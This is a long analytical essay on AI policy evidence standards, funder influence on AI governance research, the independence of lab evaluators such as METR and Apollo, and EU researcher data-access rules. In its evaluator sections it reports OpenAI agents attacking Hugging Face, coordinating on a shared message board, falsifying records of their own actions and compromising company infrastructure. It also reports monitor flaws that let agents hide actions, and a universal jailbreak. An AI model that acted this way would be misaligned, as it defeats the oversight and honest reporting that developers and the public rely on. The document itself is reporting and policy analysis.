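In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" rules. They called for a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each one, a classification of possible policies, and a plan that matches policies to circumstances. Bommasani wants policymakers to rely on rigorous evidence, which he later defined as evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods, and on scientific consensus, defined as general agreement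 among experts as such evidence accumulates.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the evidence is already biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies publish selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Developers can train a model not to insult a group of people, and testers can check that it doesn't, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits in ways that are hard to detect.

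Rare disasters are harder still. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. If a system runs n times without a disaster, the highest risk per run that this record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine flights this is 28%, so Challenger's record was compatible with a very dangerous vehicle. Lowering the figure to one in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 uneventful flights. A perfectly safe shuttle would also have completed nine clean flights, so the calculation does not show that a risk is high. But it does show why officials who wait for direct evidence of a rare disaster may learn nothing useful until it happens.

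Casper and colleagues also distrust the motives behind some calls for evidence, because tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar language to delay regulation for decades. That history is a reason to look closely at who is asking, but it doesn't make the request wrong. Scientists with no stake in AI companies ask for evidence too.

Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because governments come to understand the risk by making companies record and share information.

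They list 15 such measures, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of the 15 fully in place, while the United States and the UK each had one, a national AI institute. California and New York have since required incident reports and published safety frameworks, though the federal government has not.

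The rules mostly concern documents because companies have reasons not to write things down. Lawyers warn firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in court, and Ford lost a well-known case partly because of its internal records. Rules that require documentation remove some of the advantage of not knowing, but a duty to report incidents could still discourage a lab from looking for them unless the law also makes the lab assess its risks and monitor its models.

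Casper and colleagues anticipate two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers, and they answer that the largest labs have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones, and they answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded officials. The second answer is better. They call the cost of covering some companies by mistake "practically negligible" without estimating it, and a compulsory outside assessment that held up a release would constrain a developer much more than a food label would.

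Their complaint about undisclosed company positions also concerned the 2024 article. A disclaimer added in October 2024 said that several of its authors had unlisted affiliations, but it did not name the companies. Bommasani has since cited *Pitfalls* when acknowledging that the AI industry has "clear self-interests" in AI policy, and he thinks the conference could manage these interests much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. Neither point answers the complaint about the 2024 article. The disagreement is at least friendly, since Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani in their acknowledgements for discussing the subject with them.

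The two sides have moved closer on the main question. In July 2025, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy must help produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts should prompt policymakers to help produce it faster. Casper and colleagues could agree with that. The two sides still differ over how to treat a serious risk that experts dispute. Bommasani concedes that a search for consensus can play down extreme possibilities, as critics say has happened at the IPCC, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Stanford HAI's announcement of the July article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, admits that consensus will be difficult to reach but treats this as a reason to try.

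Each view would give researchers different work. Bommasani suggests that AI researchers try to agree on which model tests are valid and reliable, what they cost, and whether computing power is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. This would mean more expert surveys and reviews that combine existing studies, and fewer first studies of new subjects. Researchers persuaded by Casper and colleagues would work on what companies should have to record, then study what the records revealed.

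The two views would lead to different research on emotional dependence on chatbots. On the first, a researcher might ask how much chatbots add to the loneliness that social media already causes, then wait for enough studies to support a shared conclusion. On the second, the researcher would specify which facts about heavy use a company must report, so that people outside the company could do those studies. Missing data has often blocked research on technology companies, so that task seems to need doing first. But developers' records would reveal little about a worker who lost a job to a competitor's AI without ever using the product, so a government that relied on them would also narrow research.

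Governor Newsom's change of course in California can support either side. When he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he called for risk management "rooted in science and fact", and he asked for measures like the bill's only after the AI agents' attacks of 2026. Someone on Casper's side would call this a harmful delay. Someone on Bommasani's side could reply that nobody has shown the bill would have prevented the attacks. They could add that SB 53, the more modest law that followed the veto, mostly contained the kind of process rules that both sides now support.

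### Depending on a few donors

Philanthropic donors can pay for research on subjects that companies and governments avoid. US state committees, for example, omitted the risk of AI pursuing its own goals from their reports. GovAI studies such extreme risks, among other things, and relies mainly on donors. In this part of the field, donors have almost certainly widened what researchers study.

Funders may also narrow AI governance research, because the field is so small and has so few funders that one foundation's refusal can end a line of work. GovAI names three funders for 2025, and many smaller groups depend on the same small set of funders. The head of CeSIA cites an estimate of about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people working on AI safety governance, compared with 3,907 non-governmental organisations that the UN climate convention admits as observers.

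The number of donors matters less than whether they think alike. Suppose, for illustration, that each donor would reject a good but unfashionable proposal 70% of the time. The proposal has a 30% chance of being funded if there is one donor, and a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) if there are three who decide independently. If the three share advisers and read the same assessments, they may behave like a single donor, and the chance falls back towards 30%. The evidence to look for is therefore how often donors fund projects that others have rejected.

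The best-known group to be refused funding is the Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's lobbying organisation. The head of CeSIA thought its strategy was sound and its results impressive, and does not know why the large funders turned it down. They may have been cautious, since bad advocacy could make AI safety a partisan cause, whereas a failed research project only wastes money. They may also have thought less of the group than its admirers did. Either way, the refusal affected who would lobby Congress, so it is weak evidence that donors decide which questions researchers study.

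The CeSIA post criticizes funders for treating repetition as waste. Funders who insist on novelty will probably fund a wider range of research topics, even if they fund less advocacy. But they may also fund fewer attempts to check earlier findings, which is a serious loss in a field that relies so much on single studies.

In the post's clearest example of self-censorship, the writers were worried about officials, not donors. Around ten civil-society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. According to the author, the final text referred repeatedly to a "shared understanding of unacceptable risks" but named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters saw the submission as a way to start a discussion, and feared that senior officials would dismiss the whole letter if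 it named a danger they didn't believe in.

CeSIA was invited to sign the text. Its head hesitated for two weeks, pushed for the text to name the risks, then declined and sent a separate submission that named them. The author describes the other groups as thoughtful people making a defensible bet, and admits to similar caution, having once removed the page about risks from CeSIA's website to make it look more institutional.

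This is one participant's account. The author does not name the other groups or publish the drafts, and runs an organisation that promotes itself as plain-spoken. Word counts from CeSIA's analysis of the UN's consultation on AI are consistent with the account but do not confirm it. About a third of the submissions mentioned "cyber", 2% discussed biological risks and 1% mentioned "superintelligence". Some organisations may have been holding back, but many others probably work on different subjects.

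If the account is right, the drafters chose their words for a government audience, which counts against the idea that donors were responsible. The best-known donors in this field care a great deal about catastrophic risk, so a group trying to please them would have mentioned it. Researchers who hope officials will read their work can feel the same pressure to write for government, whoever pays them.

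Donors may still discourage criticism of themselves or of companies in which they have invested. The CeSIA post is slight evidence that they tolerate criticism of themselves, since its author publicly faulted funders' judgement while running an organisation that needs funding. Pressure not to criticise a donor's investments would be harder to detect, because if researchers avoided the subject themselves, there would be no rejected proposals to count. A foundation could help with part of the problem by publishing the subject of every proposal it rejected, without naming applicants, so that anyone could compare the list with what it funded.

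## Can evaluators stay independent of the labs they depend on?

Third-party evaluators are the hardest case for anyone who hopes research can serve practitioners and stay independent of them. Evaluators do research when they invent ways to measure what AI systems do, and they act as practitioners when they use those measurements to judge particular models. They also need permission from the company they are judging. An evaluator whom OpenAI rejects has no other way to study OpenAI's unreleased models, whereas a researcher whom one donor rejects can apply to another.

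The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In July and August 2026, two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms of the investigation, so readers can see where a question or a finding might have been left out.

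### From invitation to publication

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine and for how long. It invited them to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. It also limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, considers that compromise probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Limits on access can keep evaluators from investigating some questions at all, so a report can be accurate and still miss the most important events, even if the lab suppresses no findings.

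Evaluators who test a model before its release often have little time too. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published dates. METR had two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Apollo Research, a London evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough time for automated tests, but not for the studies AISI wants to run, which compare people using the model with people using only internet search.

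METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy is sensible because a leak could end the access and would harm the lab. But it also means a colleague who might have spotted a mistake may never hear about the work.

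Such terms can also keep a finished finding from the public. In a pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system the company uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two non-profits had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and could not independently disclose what was redacted. Both organisations also worked on the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, which overlapped with the pilot, but there METR was free to say whether the redactions mattered. Readers therefore have much less to go on when judging the monitoring summary.

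METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face assessment, in line with its standard policy. It accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Almost all of its income comes from donors, including foundations, individuals and pooled philanthropic funds. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading labs.

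These donors have become much more generous. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The figures are not quite comparable, since the commitments may be paid over several years. Even so, the $400,000 in credits was less than 1% of $71 million, so METR could have paid for them itself. METR would have found it harder to buy the other things OpenAI provided, such as more than 1,000 internal transcripts and permission to run its models unusually fast.

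The investigators needed so many credits because they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, as the transcripts were too long to read in full. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned this could weaken the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. With more time on site, the investigators could have checked more of the analysis by hand.

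Refusing money does not remove every doubt about an evaluator's independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also employs Tom Cunningham, one of the economists who left OpenAI in the dispute over its research. Someone who distrusts METR could therefore suspect it of favouring Anthropic or resenting OpenAI. Neither suspicion is evidence that a particular finding is wrong, but a field that recruits from a handful of companies will always face such suspicions.

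OpenAI could redact any non-public information before publication, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

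OpenAI also commented on the draft. Reuters attributed the resulting changes in tone and emphasis to OpenAI, but METR says it made these edits itself. That leaves METR responsible for the text, but it also makes OpenAI's influence harder to trace, because readers can see a redaction but can't tell when an evaluator agreed to soften a sentence.

METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The motive is partly public-spirited, since everyone would learn less if labs stopped inviting outsiders, but the effect on the text could be the same as if METR were protecting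 its own business.

Small losses at each stage can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that access, confidentiality, payment, review and the hope of future access each remove 10% of the remaining unfavourable findings. Only 59% (0.9⁵) would reach the public, even though no single stage would look like censorship.

### A pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop during training, follow decisions, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

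Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea the same day. Later that month President Trump presented technology companies with a one-page voluntary accord that encouraged them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. He called it "morally binding".

Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They went public on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

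Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to suggest that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

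OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the alleged misconduct involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further, but did not say how. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators.

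Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions has to judge many times a day which details are safe to share, and could break a written policy without meaning to conceal or leak anything. OpenAI has not said what the employees shared, and their former colleagues have not publicly taken either side, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts.

The harm to evaluation does not depend on who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If so, even an evaluator with full access to the building would learn less, because much of what employees know about a failure is unwritten and they now have a reason not to share it.

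Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. It did not cut METR off. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with staff. The details vary a good deal:

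| Evaluator | Subject | Time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Not announced | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
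| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned for 2027 | It cannot publish results on models kept for internal use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) mainly criticizes the fact that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the evaluators' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the projects worthwhile but far from employee-level access. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi considers an evaluator's main job. The three dismissed employees saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements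 as a first phase and says the norms for embedded evaluation are not settled yet.

Apollo's terms improve on the summer's in one way. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. A finding could still be left out under these terms, but readers would at least know that something was missing.

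Questions that nobody asked would go unanswered. California sued OpenAI the week the company announced the agreements, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's investigation covered only part of one of those incidents.

### When the audited company pays

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is funding the work directly because it considers the work urgent. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

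On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wanted evaluators that no leading lab owns or governs, that have no other significant business with a lab, and whose rewards do not depend on their findings. Accenture does not meet the second condition. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), days after making a similar agreement with OpenAI. So a damaging report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

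Goodfire has less at stake in any one lab's products, but it also has a reason to stay on friendly terms with labs that might want to buy it. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal is a good sign for its independence, but Goodfire might one day receive another such offer.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial audit is the obvious example, because the company being audited normally pays for it.

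Financial auditing shows the dangers of evaluators depending on the companies they evaluate. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from selling it other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but the act barred auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of managers, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

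Researchers have disagreed about how much fees affect auditors' independence. In 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that when American companies were in financial distress, auditors who earned higher fees from a client were no less likely to warn that it might go out of business. They attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client. The same year, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies paying their auditors more for other services showed more signs of managing their reported earnings.

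AI evaluators have only some of these protections. A reputation for soft reports would hurt METR with its donors and the public. But investors can sue an accounting firm over a bad audit, while nobody has an obvious claim against an evaluator that missed a dangerous behaviour. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must also announce the change and find another, whereas SB 53 doesn't require the labs it covers to use an outside evaluator. In this respect METR may be more exposed to a lab's displeasure than an accounting firm is to a client's, even though METR takes no fee.

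### Knowledge from inside

Evaluators who accept these terms can reply that they learned things no outsider could have found. METR established that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, covered the whole two months of the incident but in less depth.

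The reply is also convincing for the monitoring review. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and a way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to get around security limits. An outsider with an ordinary account could hardly have tested a monitoring system that runs only inside the company.

The investigators also learned more as their access grew. They asked OpenAI for more after each visit and received a broader set of transcripts, which METR thinks greatly strengthened the report. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that their view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. This is a strong argument both for close access and against letting the company decide when the visit ends.

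Labs' need to protect their technology doesn't fully justify the limits on evaluators' access either. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that safety inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Those inspectors have legal powers that AI model evaluators mostly lack.

Evaluators also lose access when a lab says it has fixed a problem. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. AISI is publicly funded and doesn't need labs as customers, yet it was in much the same position in April. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all of a model's safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.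 OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and released the model, but AISI had not been able to test whether the final version was still vulnerable.

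## Which arrangements let research be both useful and independent?

Apollo Research got better terms from OpenAI in November than METR and Redwood got in the summer, so evaluators can bargain. But a lab that offers good terms to one evaluator can refuse them to the next. Researchers who work on practitioners' problems also have other protections. A contract can stop a client from hiding a result, a shared fund can stop a client from choosing the researcher, and a law can give researchers access to records that only a company holds.

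### Freedom to publish

In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper versions. Dong found all four equivalent. Her contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and the company withheld it. The paper came out only in 1997, more than six years after the study ended.

A client can choose the research question without controlling the findings if the contract limits its objections. The contract needs to specify on what grounds the client may ask for changes, how long it has to ask, who settles disputes, and whether the researcher may tell readers about a cut. Confidentiality is the usual ground. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a study of an AI startup, which reviewed the manuscript only for commercially sensitive information.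 The startup did not edit or block any finding, including the finding that its developers saw little value in some legal requirements. This was an easy test of the arrangement, because that finding would embarrass few companies. Jarvers was also the startup's AI governance officer, and limits on manuscript review do not protect a researcher's job.

A clause protecting researchers' right to publish does not stop a client from withholding the next contract. The drug companies that dropped Robert Winkle when his tests became more rigorous could have done so even if his contracts had included a perfect one. A client that commissions five studies can also lose interest in four of them before anyone writes them up. If researchers registered every study publicly at the start, readers would at least know that four were missing.

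### Pooled and levied money

A company that pays a researcher's whole budget can put all of it at risk by threatening to stop. If ten funders pay equal shares, each can put only a tenth at risk. If a law requires them all to pay, none can credibly threaten to stop.

Pooling funds does less to counter interests that all the funders share. For example, every lab might prefer research on how people misuse chatbots to research on how chatbots affect people. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, addresses this problem by taking roughly equal core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers. Its own scientific committees choose the projects. In the 1990s, industry groups disputed a Harvard study that linked fine particles to early deaths, and the institute had a separate team reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the result,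 which strengthened the case for rules that vehicle makers would have to pay for.

A levy goes further, because companies cannot withdraw from it. Italy has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend on promoting medicines to doctors, and its medicines agency has used the money for independent research. In AI, a 0.1% levy on $12 billion of revenue would raise $12 million, enough to fund an institute the size of GovAI, so raising enough money is not the main obstacle. But whoever distributed the money would gain the power over research that the companies lost. An agency that rewarded the most productive groups could also reinforce industrial selection.

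The funding pools for AI governance research are mostly voluntary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, lists ten sources or recommenders of gifts in its funding statement. The statement says that RAND staff initiated the work independently and that donors have no influence over findings. Some of the ten are connected, since Good Ventures has supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away. GovAI's three named funders for 2025 are also all linked to the list, one of them through its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. RAND's assurances cover only the choice of project and the findings, and donors still decide whether a centre on the subject exists.

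Some institutes protect their independence by refusing certain funding. Data & Society, a New York research institute, does not accept funding that would affect its ability to work without outside interference, though the institute itself has to judge which funding would do so.

### Declared interests

Disclosure rules take little effort and don't change the research itself. They help readers discount a study if its authors declare their ties, which many social media researchers did not do. The rules work better when someone checks the disclosures. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that, under the Act, researchers who want a platform's internal data must disclose their funding and possible conflicts of interest and go through independent vetting.

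Even an honest declaration of a conflict of interest may not help the reader much. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. Their advisers had seen the jar up close but earned more if the estimate was high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The effect may be weaker in research because scientists can check a paper's methods, but an official with an hour for each proposal is closer to the estimators' position.

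### The EU's right of access to data

Researchers used to study social media with tools that companies offered voluntarily and could withdraw. X ended its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act now requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data. It applies to research on "systemic risks" to the EU, such as illegal content or threats to elections, fundamental rights and children.

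The law gives researchers two ways to get data from companies. Since 2023, they have been able to ask a company directly for data that anyone can see on its site. According to the European Commission (2025), they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. The second route covers data the public cannot see, such as which posts a platform showed to whom. It requires approval from a national regulator and opened only in October 2025.

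X's conduct on the first route is the best-documented case. For five months after the rule took effect, X had no process for assessing requests and granted none. It later told the Commission that only three employees worked on them, all part-time. Staff often asked for more information about one point and then refused the request because of another, and in May 2024 X accepted 4.7% of applications. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) takes these details from the Commission's decision to fine X €120 million, a third of it for obstructing researchers.

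Poor applications are unlikely to be the whole explanation for X's low acceptance rate, because the Commission rejected X's main grounds for refusal. It decided that X could not require researchers to work in the EU or belong to an institution, steer them towards paid access costing $5,000 a month or more, or forbid eligible researchers to collect public pages with automated tools. It also rejected X's argument that research must concern the platform's design and deal exclusively with the EU, and said that small, qualitative and exploratory studies can qualify. If the Commission had accepted that argument, X could have used its reading of "systemic risk" to choose the research questions.

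In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to provide free access, speed up its vetting and lift its ban on scraping by eligible researchers. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, welcomes the plan but says the Commission disclosed too little to judge it. X had not granted direct access for any of the applications that researchers had logged in a public tracker. An EU advisory board of national regulators found the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has six months to carry out the plan before an outside audit, so nobody will know until 2027 whether the fine worked.

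The second route has the advantage that a regulator, not the company, decides who qualifies, but it has been slow and demanding. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied on the day the route opened, asking for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team went through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It refused the request in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi explain that the team failed to prove its members were researchers because it had sent documents in the wrong language. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests.

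Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, because they had prepared the request like a grant application when it was a legal procedure that needed the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the system, so other applicants are likely to know less than they did. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A year earlier, 116 researchers had answered a survey on this kind of access by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes a likely reason for the gap. Researchers often need data to win a grant, and they need a grant to pay for the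 time and legal help that an application takes.

Researchers who get access to a company's data still depend on the company to produce it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that the data researchers retrieve through official tools differ from what ordinary users see. Applicants may also not know what internal data exist. Platforms must publish catalogues, but the European Commission does not require these to be complete, and researchers may request unlisted data. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that regulators want precise requests, which are hard to write without having seen the data. At a Paris meeting in November, a Commission official accepted that researchers would have to cross-check platforms' figures against advertising registers, transparency reports and court documents, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation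 reste verrouillée*.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk, reports that the EU has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for AI platforms. A researcher could therefore ask a regulator for the usage records needed to study emotional dependence on chatbots. The Act is less help to an evaluator like METR because it covers services with millions of users, not models that a lab keeps for itself.

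### Protection for outside testers

Researchers can collect some evidence without a company's help, but they risk a lawsuit. X has sued researchers over data access, and Facebook threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch in 2021. The Commission's decision on scraping gives eligible researchers a way to answer such threats. However, Marsh and Seiling note that X can still detect and block a scraper, and that the researcher must then prove eligibility to get the block lifted.

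People who test AI models have less protection. A lab's terms of service may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, and the lab can close the account of anyone who tries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposed that labs promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts for it. Someone has to decide what counts as good faith, since a criminal looking for a jailbreak types much the same things as a tester. If the lab decides, it may deny protection to a tester who has embarrassed it, so independent bodies would be better placed to vet testers. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not help outside testers, because they cover a developer's employees.

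### Research done with practitioners

Supporters of co-production, in which practitioners help to choose the question, gather the evidence or interpret the results, think it gives people a reason to use research that publication and data rights do not provide. *The dark side of coproduction* (Oliver, Kothari and Mays, 2019) identifies four arguments for co-production in health research. It may improve the research, make people more likely to use it, share power more fairly, or win political support for the findings.

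The study by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos is a small test of the first two arguments. The startup makes software that supports training and work in industry. None of its products were high-risk under the EU AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare. The researchers drew 14 requirements for developers from the text of the Act, such as logging what a system does and telling people when they are dealing with an AI.

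In November 2025 eight employees, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes on the list, the most time the company's leaders would pay for. Working in three groups, they wrote down what they already did and suggested ways to meet each requirement. They then placed the suggestions together on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers and the chief technology officer turned the chart into a 12-month plan, and the tasks went into the software the team used for all its other work.

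Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. They had been planning better logs because customers' descriptions of errors were often incomplete, and one open-source tool could both meet the logging requirement and help them diagnose errors. They found that they had already met other requirements. For example, a later check confirmed that the product's icons and messages told users about the AI. The developers saw technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as burdens. They said the value of documentation apart from compliance was "negligible".

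The developers rated requirements that helped users or themselves as high-impact, and those that mainly served auditors and regulators as low-impact. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining the second group as ways to understand and improve a product. That may help with documentation, but the ratings also show a weakness of co-production. An auditor looking for unreported incidents needs the records that the developers valued least. If researchers had asked only these eight people which problems to study, they would have heard little about verification. Including an auditor would be an obvious remedy, although the developers might then speak less freely.

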